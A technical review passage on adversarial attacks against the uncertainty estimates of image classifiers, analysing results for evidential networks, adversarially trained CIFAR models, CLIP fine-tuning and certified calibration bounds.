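Researchers have hardly tested attacks on the EU of ensembles, dropout networks or Bayesian networks trained on CIFAR-100. Ledda and colleagues used the dataset only as a source of unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues trained on it but tested only natural corruptions. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets. They included FGSM and PGD attacks on a single model to compare how uncertainty measures respond, and stated that they were not claiming robustness. Obadinma and colleagues attacked the calibration of CIFAR-100 classifiers, but measured confidence rather than disagreement.

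This gap matters because the CIFAR-10 results may not hold on CIFAR-100. The members of a CIFAR-100 ensemble probably disagree more before any attack, so an over-confidence attack might need a larger perturbation budget. However, many CIFAR-100 classes look alike, so a small perturbation might be enough to make the members disagree.

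## Results for Dirichlet and evidential networks

A Dirichlet network calculates its uncertainty from one set of parameters, so an attacker only needs to change those parameters and doesn't have to make ensemble members agree. Kopetzki and colleagues ran the largest study of such attacks and concluded that none of the four networks they tested gives robust uncertainty estimates. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but some of their most striking numbers mainly reflect lost accuracy.

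### Moving the mean and the strength

A perturbation can change a Dirichlet distribution's mean, which gives the predicted probabilities, its strength $S$, or both. Suppose a network with three classes (cat, dog and frog) gives a clean picture of a cat the parameters (34, 4, 2). The table compares this output with four possible results of an attack, with entropies in nats:

| Result | Parameters | Mean | $S$ | Vacuity | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
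|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (34, 4, 2) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 40 | 0.075 | 0.518 | 0.023 |
| Strength halved | (17, 2, 1) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 20 | 0.15 | 0.518 | 0.044 |
| Cat and dog swapped | (4, 34, 2) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 40 | 0.075 | 0.518 | 0.023 |
| Wrong label, weak | (2, 3, 1) | (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) | 6 | 0.5 | 1.011 | 0.145 |
| Wrong label, strong | (4, 94, 2) | (0.04, 0.94, 0.02) | 100 | 0.03 | 0.265 | 0.009 |

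Halving the strength leaves every probability unchanged, so only a measure that depends on strength can detect the attack. Swapping the cat and dog parameters makes the label wrong but changes none of the uncertainty measures, because they don't depend on which class has which parameter. The last row is the worst case because the label is wrong and the network looks more certain than on the clean image by every measure in the table. A system that rejects uncertain images would accept this image before the clean one.

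An ordinary label attack tends to push an evidential network towards this worst case, because none of the network's parameters can fall below 1. If the attack removes all the evidence for "cat", the parameters become (1, 4, 2) and that class still has a probability of 0.14. To lower the probability to 0.01, the attack must raise the strength to at least 100, which it can do only by adding evidence for the wrong classes.

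The same minimum limits vacuity. If the predicted class has probability $p$, the other $K-1$ parameters add up to $S(1-p)$, which must be at least $K-1$. Therefore

$$\frac{K}{S} \le \frac{K}{K-1}\,(1-p).$$

With ten classes, a prediction with a probability of 0.95 has a vacuity of at most 0.056, whether it is right or wrong. Confident mistakes therefore have low vacuity however the network was trained, so vacuity cannot be used to detect them.

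### The four networks

Kopetzki and colleagues compared four ways of producing the parameters:

- PostNet estimates how densely the training images of each class surround the image in feature space, and converts the density into evidence.
- PriorNet trains towards fixed targets, usually 10 for the right class and 1 for the others on familiar images, and 1 for every class on OOD images.
- DDNet fits a Dirichlet distribution to the predictions of an ensemble, in this case one of five networks.
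- EvNet is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues. The loss printed in the paper leaves out their penalty on evidence for the wrong classes.

The study used a small convolutional network for MNIST and the larger VGG16 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over five training runs. The attacks were FGSM and PGD with $\ell_2$ radii from 0.1 to 4.0. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.5 matches the usual CIFAR-10 budget. *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (Charpentier, 2024), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors, counts more than 138,800 attack settings across datasets, attacks, radii, networks and random seeds.

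### Separating right answers from wrong ones

One of their tests asks whether right answers still have lower uncertainty than wrong ones after a PGD label attack. On CIFAR-10, with strength as the measure of confidence, PostNet's AUC-PR fell from 98.7 to 0.3. Each cell below gives the AUC-PR followed by the accuracy, both in percent:

| Radius | PostNet | PriorNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
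| 0 | 98.7 / 89.5 | 92.9 / 88.2 | 97.6 / 86.1 | 97.9 / 89.8 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 / 73.5 | 77.7 / 77.8 | 91.8 / 73.9 | 85.9 / 71.7 |
| 0.2 | 56.2 / 51.7 | 60.5 / 68.4 | 78.3 / 59.1 | 57.2 / 48.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 / 13.2 | 37.6 / 54.0 | 18.1 / 20.5 | 10.2 / 11.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 24.9 / 37.9 | 0.8 / 1.5 | 4.0 / 2.7 |
| 4.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.4 |

To interpret these numbers, we need to know which predictions count as positives. The paper's text gives wrong predictions the label 1, which would normally make them the positives, but the results rule this out. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that part of the space of precision–recall curves is out of reach for any ranking, and that the size of this region depends only on the proportion of positives. AUC-PR therefore has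 a minimum above zero. If a share $\pi$ of the predictions are positives and all of them rank last, the precision at recall $r$ is $\pi r/(\pi r + 1 - \pi)$, and the area under the curve is

$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln(1-\pi).$$

At radius 4.0, 99.7% of PostNet's predictions were wrong. If these errors were the positives, even the worst ranking would score 98.3, not 0.3. The positives must therefore be the correct predictions, so the chance level equals the accuracy.

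A random score would thus have fallen by 89.2 points, from 89.5 to 0.3, while PostNet's fell by 98.4. About nine tenths of PostNet's fall would have happened even if its uncertainty estimates had been useless from the start, because almost no correct predictions remained.

However, the ranking got worse at much smaller radii than the headline numbers suggest. On a rescaled AUC-PR, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, PostNet dropped from 0.88 on clean images to 0.57 at radius 0.1 and 0.09 at radius 0.2. DDNet held up best, with 0.47 at radius 0.2. PriorNet kept the highest accuracy at radius 0.5, but its ranking was already random at radius 0.1. A network can therefore resist label attacks fairly well even when its uncertainty estimates no longer identify its errors.

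At radius 0.5, PostNet's ranking was almost completely reversed. Its score of 7.8 is well below the chance level of 13.2 and close to the minimum of 6.9. A likely reason is that the attack gave most images strong evidence for a wrong class, while the few that kept their label lost much of their evidence for the right one.

The networks withstood larger perturbations on MNIST. With differential entropy as the measure, PostNet scored 98.7 at radius 0.5, where its accuracy was 96.8%. At radius 1.0, its accuracy was 89.6% and its score was 89.5, which is no better than chance at that accuracy.

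### Detecting label attacks

Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether attacked images have higher uncertainty than clean ones. Their scores fit a test set with equal numbers of each, for which chance is 50 and the lowest possible AUC-PR is 30.7. The table gives results for differential entropy:

| Network | CIFAR-10, PGD, radius 0.2 | CIFAR-10, PGD, radius 4.0 | CIFAR-10, FGSM, radius 4.0 | MNIST, PGD, radius 0.5 | MNIST, PGD, radius 4.0 |
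|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 66.9 | 31.2 | 73.8 | 83.4 | 50.1 |
| PriorNet | 56.0 | 35.4 | 62.5 | 97.1 | 82.9 |
| DDNet | 60.5 | 31.4 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 86.3 |
| EvNet | 46.9 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 59.8 |

A score near 31 means that the network was more certain about nearly all the attacked images than about the clean ones. In one example, PGD changed the prediction for a correctly classified frog image to deer or bird, with similar or greater certainty. Smith and Gal had found the same reversal in the entropy of dropout networks.

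At radius 4.0, by contrast, FGSM cut DDNet's accuracy to 6.0%, but differential entropy was usually higher on the attacked images. Someone who tested only FGSM would have concluded that DDNet's uncertainty gives some warning of an attack.

The paper's conclusion that no Dirichlet network can detect PGD label attacks, whatever the uncertainty measure, is too broad. PriorNet and DDNet detected them fairly well on MNIST even at radius 4.0, where almost all their labels were wrong. But this attack did not target uncertainty, and one that did might well evade them. Detection also isn't always desirable by the paper's own standard that a small perturbation should leave uncertainty unchanged. At radius 0.5, PriorNet still labelled 97.4% of the attacked digits correctly, but its detection score of 97.1 means it was less certain about most of them than about clean digits.

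In the CIFAR-10 results, one set of PGD scores was probably copied from another by mistake. The paper prints the same 24 scores for differential entropy and for strength, although the two measures give different scores on the other datasets.

The other suspicious result is PostNet's at radius 4.0, where it scored 31.2 with strength but 80.7 with mutual information. The attacked images looked much more certain than the clean ones when measured by strength, but much less certain when measured by mutual information. PostNet's parameters are all at least 1, and for ten such parameters with a large sum $S$, mutual information lies between about $3.8/S$ and $4.5/S$. The two measures should therefore rank images almost identically, as they did for the other three networks. Rounding error is a plausible cause, because the mutual information of a very strong Dirichlet distribution is the difference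 between two nearly equal numbers.

### Attacking the uncertainty directly

For the third task, the attacker used PGD to change differential entropy directly. One version raised it on familiar images only, and the other lowered it on OOD images only. The OOD images were house numbers from SVHN for CIFAR-10 and Japanese characters from KMNIST for MNIST. None of the networks had trained on either dataset.

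The paper's main results use AUC-PR, again with text and numbers that disagree about the positive class. AUROC avoids this problem. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN it was, in percent:

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.2 | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.5 | SVHN attacked, radius 0.2 | SVHN attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 33.5 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 14.8 |
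| DDNet | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 66.1 | 26.2 |
| EvNet | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 60.7 | 47.9 |

At the usual budget of 0.5, every score is below 50, so the networks tended to rate house numbers as more familiar than the photographs they had trained on. This result does not come from lost accuracy, which accounts for most of the fall in PostNet's AUC-PR for telling right answers from wrong ones.

MNIST was again harder to attack. At radius 0.5, PriorNet still scored 99.0 under attacks on the digits and 99.1 under attacks on the characters. It was the best network on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, even before any attack. EvNet was much more vulnerable to attacks on the characters, which lowered its score from 81.2 to 35.4, than to attacks on the digits, which lowered it to 74.6.

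EvNet's results also depend heavily on the uncertainty measure. With strength instead of differential entropy, its AUROC on MNIST and KMNIST was 35.9 even without an attack. Differential entropy depends on both the total evidence and how it is divided among the classes. For ten classes and a strength of 20, it is −13.9 if the evidence is spread evenly and −18.0 if it all belongs to one class. A Japanese character that resembles several digits could produce a lot of total evidence and therefore look familiar by strength but unfamiliar by differential entropy.

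### Adversarial training and smoothing as remedies

Kopetzki and colleagues tried adversarial training on images from label attacks and on images from attacks on differential entropy. Training on label attacks barely improved even the accuracy of the predicted labels. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, accuracy under PGD went from 13.2% to 12.8% for PostNet, from 54.0% to 55.8% for PriorNet, from 20.5% to 23.6% for DDNet and from 11.5% to 14.6% for EvNet. Adversarial training usually improves accuracy under attack far more than this, so its failure to protect the uncertainty estimates here is weak evidence against the method in general.

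Their other remedy was randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, has the network classify each copy as familiar or OOD, and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, the answer provably cannot change within a certain $\ell_2$ radius. In the 2020 version of the paper, the guaranteed answers were often useless. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and ordinary training, PriorNet certified 100% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar, but none of the house numbers as OOD. PostNet did the reverse. The certified percentage for one group means little without the percentage for the other. Training on noisy images gave a better balance. DDNet, for example, certified 68.6% of the familiar images and 86.3% of the OOD ones at $\sigma = 0.1$.

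The version that Kopetzki and colleagues published in 2021 introduced median smoothing, which needs no threshold between familiar and OOD. It calculates the uncertainty of each noisy copy and reports the median. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $r$ can move the median no further than the percentiles

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

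of the values around the clean image. For a perturbation half the size of $\sigma$, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. They reported that median smoothing made the networks significantly more robust, whereas adversarial training had only a minor effect.

Median smoothing takes many passes per image, which gives up the main advantage of a Dirichlet network, that it needs only one. It guarantees that the uncertainty estimate is stable, but not that the original estimate was correct. Later work, such as *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024), certifies the label and the uncertainty together.

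### Evidential networks on CIFAR-100

EvNet had no penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, and an experiment from December 2025 suggests that this omission matters. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 with different weights on this penalty, which they call incorrect-evidence regularisation. They then attacked the test images with FGSM.

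Accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low even though the predicted labels had become unreliable. With a larger penalty, vacuity was higher on the attacked images, but the network was also less accurate.

The loss function helps to explain the low vacuity. For an image of class $y$ it is $\ln(S/\alpha_y)$, which is small only when the right class has a high probability. With a hundred classes and no parameter below 1, a probability of 0.99 requires a strength of at least 9,900, which makes vacuity at most about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the evidence into the thousands, and without the penalty, little prevents a perturbed image from getting just as much evidence for a wrong class.

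The loss of accuracy comes from images for which the network produces no evidence. Pandey and colleagues proved that the gradient of the usual evidential losses vanishes for such images, so the network stops learning from them. They demonstrated this by training a network on just four MNIST digits. It learned two of them, produced almost no evidence for the others, and stayed at 50% accuracy. A strong penalty on wrong evidence causes the network to produce no evidence for more of the training images.

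Their remedy is an extra loss term, weighted by vacuity, that raises the score of the right class when that score is negative. With a strong penalty on CIFAR-100, the remedy raised accuracy from 34.3% to about 70%. ECE worsened from 1.6% to 26.4%, but it was low at first only because the network gave nearly uniform predictions for many images and was seldom right. The FGSM experiment did not use this remedy, so it doesn't show whether a network can have both good accuracy and high vacuity under attack.

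It also leaves stronger attacks untested. With a hundred classes, an output that gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9 has a vacuity of at most 0.101, whatever the penalty. High vacuity on an attacked image therefore means that one step of FGSM left the network without a confident answer. PGD could continue until a wrong class had a high probability, which would force vacuity down. The penalty might make such images hard to reach within the budget, or it might only stop single-step attacks. Finding out would require running PGD against the label and, separately, against vacuity, over a range of budgets.

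## Results for adversarially trained and certified classifiers

Adversarial training teaches a network to label perturbed images correctly, but sets no target for its uncertainty. The uncertainty estimates of networks trained this way still seem to change less under attack than those of ordinary networks. This is partly because their confidence is low on nearly every image. Some training methods that make the predicted labels more robust also make errors harder to recognise.

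### A two-class argument

Ledda and colleagues argue in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that a defence against label attacks also protects uncertainty. They consider an image whose true class is A with probability $z$ and B with probability $1-z$. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the network to predict $z$ itself. During adversarial training, an attacker lowers the probability of whichever label the image carries, by up to an amount $\beta$. If the network gives A a probability of $q$ on the clean image, its expected loss under attack is

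$$-z \ln(q-\beta) - (1-z)\ln(1-q-\beta).$$

The loss is lowest at $q = z - \beta(2z-1)$, which is closer to one half than $z$ is. For example, if $z$ is 0.95 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at $q = 0.77$, and the entropy on the clean image rises from 0.199 to 0.539 nats. As $\beta$ approaches 0.5, the best $q$ approaches one half for every image.

The uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach, should be smaller for classifiers whose labels are hard to change. With two classes, entropy peaks at the decision boundary, which is harder for an attacker to reach in these classifiers. Lowering the entropy to a fixed value also requires a larger reduction, because their entropy starts higher.

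However, a higher starting entropy does not by itself shrink the span. In the example, the attacker can move the prediction anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97, which gives a span of 0.549 nats. If an ordinary network predicts 0.95 and the attacker can move it by the same 0.2, the prediction ranges from 0.75 to 1 and the span is nearly the same, at 0.562 nats. Any real reduction requires a smaller $\beta$, meaning that perturbations have less effect on the output.

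The argument also assumes that there are only two classes, that the network has no epistemic uncertainty (EU), that training has reached an equilibrium, that $\beta$ is fixed and equal in both directions, and that both labels occur for the same image. If an image is always an A, the second term of the loss disappears and the best prediction is 1, whatever $\beta$ is. Most CIFAR-10 images look unambiguous to people, so the low confidence of real robust networks probably has another cause. One possible cause is that a network whose output changes little within the budget can't switch quickly from one class to another, so its confidence stays low over a wide region around each boundary.

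### Fifteen robust CIFAR-10 networks

Ledda and colleagues ran over-confidence and under-confidence attacks on 15 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, using 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, 150 steps of PGD and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table lists seven of the networks under their RobustBench names. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under the strongest known label attack, and a positive signed ECE means the network is under-confident.

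| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Signed ECE, clean | After over-confidence attack | After under-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang2021Stable | 93.7% | 64.2% | 0.149 (unreliable) | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Addepalli2022Efficient | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Cui2023Decoupled | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Peng2023Robust | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
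| Gowal2021Improving (larger version) | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Xu2023Exploring | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Peng2023Robust had the highest robust accuracy of the 15 classifiers, but still mislabelled nearly three images in ten under attack. Kang2021Stable has the smallest span, but its architecture, based on differential equations, tends to obscure the gradients that PGD needs. The strongest known label attack on it uses perturbations transferred from another network, so Ledda and colleagues mark its span as unreliable.

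The other 14 spans range from 0.335 to 0.920 nats, out of a possible 2.303. All 14 networks were under-confident on clean images, and the over-confidence attack moved each network's signed ECE closer to zero, which looks like an improvement on this metric.

The experiment has no ordinary network for comparison, so it can't show how much of the span adversarial training removes. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares the calibration of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. It uses four attacks with a budget of 8/255, which raise or lower the confidence in either the true label or the predicted one without changing the predicted label. The worst attack raised the ordinary network's ECE from 3.1% to 18.8%, and the adversarially trained network's from 20.7% to 25.6%. Adversarial training therefore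 reduced the increase in ECE from 15.7 percentage points to 4.9, but the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated before any attack than the ordinary one was after the worst attack.

### When a small span means constant doubt

Addepalli2022Efficient has the smallest reliable span, although its robust accuracy is among the lowest of the 15 networks. On clean images, it is right about 86% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 47%. Across the 14 networks with reliable spans, the span has a rank correlation of −0.84 with under-confidence on clean images and −0.44 with robust accuracy, so it is more closely related to a network's general lack of confidence than to its resistance to label attacks. Ledda and colleagues accept that networks with high entropy may look robust on this measure.

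Rescaling a network's scores can alone produce the same effect. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker can move the difference between their scores anywhere from 1 to 4. The entropy then ranges from 0.090 to 0.582 nats, a span of 0.492. Dividing all scores by four makes the difference range from 0.25 to 1 and the entropy from 0.582 to 0.685, a span of only 0.103. The predicted labels, the attack and the order of the images by uncertainty stay the same. A fairer comparison would first rescale each network so that its average confidence on clean images matched its accuracy, then measure the span.

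An attack's effect also varies from image to image, which averages don't show. Engstrom2019Robustness and three similar networks gave most clean images an entropy near 0.1. The under-confidence attack left some images near that value and moved others to about 1.6. The standard deviation of the span across images was 0.579 nats for Engstrom2019Robustness and 0.120 for Addepalli2022Efficient.

### Unfamiliar images under an over-confidence attack

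Ledda and colleagues also tested how well six of the networks could separate 8,000 CIFAR-10 images from 800 images of ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned, using entropy as the score. They perturbed only the unfamiliar images. For five networks, AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 at a budget of 8/255, a large drop but still better than chance. Their 2023 attacks had made undefended networks more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. The caption of the new results calls the attack under-confidence, but the text describes an over-confidence attack, which fits the drop in AUROC.

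Xu2023Exploring was the exception. Its AUROC before the attack, 0.840, was the highest of the six, but it fell to 0.587 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.348 at 8/255. At 8/255, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted every unfamiliar one. Anyone who chose among the six by their results on clean images would have picked the network that failed. It also had the largest span of all 15 networks, so in this case a large span did indicate vulnerability to the attack.

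When the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits, the same network had the highest AUROC both before the attack (0.943) and after it (0.914). The other five networks scored only 0.60–0.78 on clean digits, although digits look much less like CIFAR-10 photographs than other photographs do. Ledda and colleagues suggest that entropy is an aleatoric measure and so responds poorly to images far from the training data. That would explain the five low scores but not the sixth network's high score.

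All 15 networks are deterministic, so their entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, and the experiments don't show whether adversarial training protects estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues chose deterministic networks because few robust Bayesian networks are publicly available.

### A controlled comparison of training methods

The RobustBench networks differ in architecture and training data as well as in training method. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, from July 2026, reports a benchmark that holds most of these factors constant. The researchers trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. They compared six existing methods:

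- AT is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.
- TRADES trains on clean labels and adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image.
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP also perturb the network's weights during training.
- IKL-AT replaces the divergence in TRADES with a modified version called IKL.
- TRADES-EMFF adds evidence from several layers of the network.

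The paper's own method, EV-AT, produces a Dirichlet distribution. The main metric is AUGRC, where lower is better. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the larger architecture with basic augmentation. The AUROC values, which measure only the ranking, are calculated from the reported accuracy and AUGRC.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Error AUROC, clean | Error AUROC, AutoAttack |
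|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.123 | 0.87 | 0.975 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.965 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.128 | 0.80 | 0.930 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.113 | 0.81 | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.113 | 0.81 | 0.932 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 0.140 | 0.80 | 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.107 | 0.86 | 0.970 |

The researchers conclude that higher robust accuracy does not reliably come with better AUGRC. Averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT is more accurate than AT (69.9% versus 68.1%) but has a slightly worse AUGRC (0.080 versus 0.079). However, one of their examples is wrong. They describe IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP with basic augmentation as accurate under attack but comparatively weak in AUGRC, when these two have the best AUGRC of the six existing methods.

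AUROC supports their concern better. AT ranks its errors best of the seven methods on both clean and attacked images, and the four methods related to TRADES rank theirs clearly worse. IKL-AT has a better AUGRC than AT under attack only because it makes fewer mistakes. The AUROC values under AutoAttack are inflated for every method, partly because AutoAttack returns the original image wherever it can't change the label.

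With another augmentation, AugMix, a system that tolerates errors in 5% of its accepted predictions could accept 26% of the images under AutoAttack with TRADES-AWP, 23% with IKL-AT and 18% with TRADES-EMFF.

### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT trains in three steps:

1. The network processes a clean image and outputs Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_k$. An evidential loss rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others.
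2. PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the logarithms of these parameters most, as measured by IKL.
3. A penalty on the remaining difference between the clean and perturbed log-parameters trains the network to reduce it.

The method uses logarithms because they determine both the predicted probabilities and the strength $S$. If no log-parameter changes by more than $\rho$, then $S$ changes by at most a factor of $e^\rho$ and each class probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, these limits are about 11% and 22%. Training encourages small changes but doesn't guarantee that they stay within any particular $\rho$.

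Using IKL also weakens the protection of $S$, because IKL depends only on differences between the log-parameters. If an attack doubled every parameter, these differences and the penalty would stay the same, but vacuity would halve. The method therefore protects the class probabilities more directly than the amount of evidence, which indicates EU.

EV-AT is most directly comparable to IKL-AT, which uses the same learning schedule, weight perturbation and divergence. Averaged over clean and AutoAttack images and all augmentations, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 0.065, compared with 69.9% and 0.080 for IKL-AT. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255, EV-AT had an accuracy of 83.0% and an AUGRC of 0.025, compared with 81.4% and 0.036. On CIFAR-100, EV-AT also matched or beat the best existing combinations of accuracy and AUGRC. When every method used entropy as its uncertainty score,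 EV-AT still led, but by a smaller margin. With the Cutout augmentation, its average AUGRC over clean images and 100-step PGD was 0.080, compared with 0.085 for TRADES-AWP.

Much of EV-AT's gain over plain AT comes from higher accuracy. AT ranks errors slightly better than EV-AT with basic augmentation and with Cutout, but worse with AutoAugment.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of EV-AT, using AugMix and averaging over clean and AutoAttack images:

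| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 0.067 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the evidential loss | 69.6% | 0.079 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5% | 0.082 |
| Alignment of the parameters themselves | 67.3% | 0.103 |
| Alignment of the class probabilities | 64.6% | 0.104 |
| No alignment | 20.1% | 0.377 |
| Ordinary label attack during training | 71.3% | 0.064 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where an ordinary label attack in step 2 gave a better AUGRC than the attack on the Dirichlet parameters, at almost the same accuracy. Attacking the Dirichlet parameters therefore does not explain the method's success. The row without alignment is weak evidence about the effect of alignment, because that network labelled only 39% of clean images correctly. Evidential networks normally reach about 90% on CIFAR-10, so its training probably failed for a reason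 other than the missing alignment.

All the evaluation attacks, AutoAttack and PGD, try to change the predicted label. EV-AT's good AUGRC shows that its errors tend to have high uncertainty when the attacker ignores uncertainty. The benchmark does not include an attack like ACE, which raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. Such an attack could do much more damage.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

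Ledda and colleagues conclude that existing robust networks protect uncertainty estimates, so no special defence is needed. Obadinma and colleagues had proposed two such defences, one of which trains on images from their maximum miscalibration attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, however, reports that several robust training methods make uncertainty estimates less useful and need a remedy.

The studies measured different things. A network that assigns high uncertainty to every input has a small span, but it can still have a poor AUROC because its correct and incorrect predictions get similar uncertainty values.

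The same training methods come out in opposite order on span and error ranking. Engstrom2019Robustness, which uses standard adversarial training (AT), has the second-largest of the 15 spans, while Cui2023Decoupled, from the paper that introduced IKL-AT, has the second-smallest reliable span. In the controlled benchmark, AT ranks its errors better than IKL-AT. The comparison is loose because the RobustBench networks differ in architecture and training data, but it fits the idea that some methods get small spans by compressing all entropies into a narrow range.

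The two studies also used different attacks. Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy directly but did not test whether it still distinguished misclassified CIFAR-10 images from correctly classified ones. The 2026 benchmark included that test, but only under attacks on the predicted label. A useful next test would be to run an attack like ACE on the benchmark's networks and measure AUROC.

### Fine-tuning CLIP

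CLIP compares an image with a text description of each class, so it can classify CIFAR images without training on CIFAR labels. Label attacks often lower its entropy, as described earlier. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, first released in December 2025, proposes a remedy called UCAT. UCAT converts CLIP's similarity scores into Dirichlet parameters, then fine-tunes the image encoder on perturbed TinyImageNet images. The loss combines cross-entropy on the perturbed image with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Dirichlet distributions for the perturbed and clean images. Unlike EV-AT's penalty, this divergence rises when an attack changes only the Dirichlet strength.

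Fine-tuning reduced the fall in entropy and made the predicted labels much more robust. With a budget of only 1/255, AutoAttack cut the original model's accuracy from 88.0% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.5% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100. The same attack cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 81.8% to 42.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.5% to 23.0% on CIFAR-100. Aligning only the softmax probabilities worked less well, giving 45.1% accuracy on clean images and 28.8% under attack across all 16 datasets, compared with 54.2% and 30.6% for the full method.

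The paper also separates aleatoric uncertainty (AU), measured by expected entropy, from epistemic uncertainty (EU), measured by $K/(S+K)$ for $K$ classes and Dirichlet strength $S$, and reports that attacks can distort both. The researchers calculated AU at CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, a constant that divides the similarity scores. They calculated EU at 0.07, because at 0.01 $S$ was so large that EU was practically zero. The two measures therefore come from different Dirichlet distributions, so these results don't show whether an attack turns one kind of uncertainty into the other.

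They state that such rescaling changes the size of the values but not their order. This isn't always true of entropy. For example, with three classes, one prediction might be split evenly between two classes, with almost nothing on the third, while another has scores of 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying the scores by five leaves the first prediction's entropy at about 0.69 nats but lowers the second's from 0.98 to 0.08, so the second prediction was the more uncertain of the two and becomes the less uncertain.

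### Certified limits on calibration

An empirical test can miss a stronger attack, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation up to a stated size. Emde and colleagues built certificates for calibration on top of randomized smoothing, averaging a network's probabilities over the noisy copies of an image. Smoothing limits this averaged confidence as well as protecting the label. If the confidence is $c$ on the clean image and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $R$ can move it no further than

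$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(c) - R/\sigma\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(c) + R/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For $c = 0.8$, $R = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limits are 0.63 and 0.91. In practice $c$ is an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of error, usually set at 0.1%.

The limits on confidence also bound the Brier score. Emde and colleagues use a version of the score that averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No perturbation within the radius can make this average worse than it would be with every right answer at its lower confidence limit and every wrong answer at its upper limit. In the example, a right answer's contribution rises from 0.04 to 0.13 at these limits, and a wrong answer's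 from 0.64 to 0.83.

The ECE bound is harder to compute because ECE depends on which images share a bin. A right answer with low confidence and a wrong answer with high confidence can cancel if they fall into the same bin, so the worst case for the Brier score may not be the worst case for ECE. Emde and colleagues search jointly for the confidences and bins that give the largest ECE. Their numerical solver may miss the true maximum, so the bound is approximate and not guaranteed.

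They also introduced adversarial calibration training, which fine-tunes a smoothed network on perturbations that maximise the Brier score or the ECE bound. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks with nearly the best certified accuracy at each radius, where certified accuracy is the share of images with a label that is right and guaranteed. Each cell gives the bound for ordinary adversarial training, followed by the better of the two new versions:

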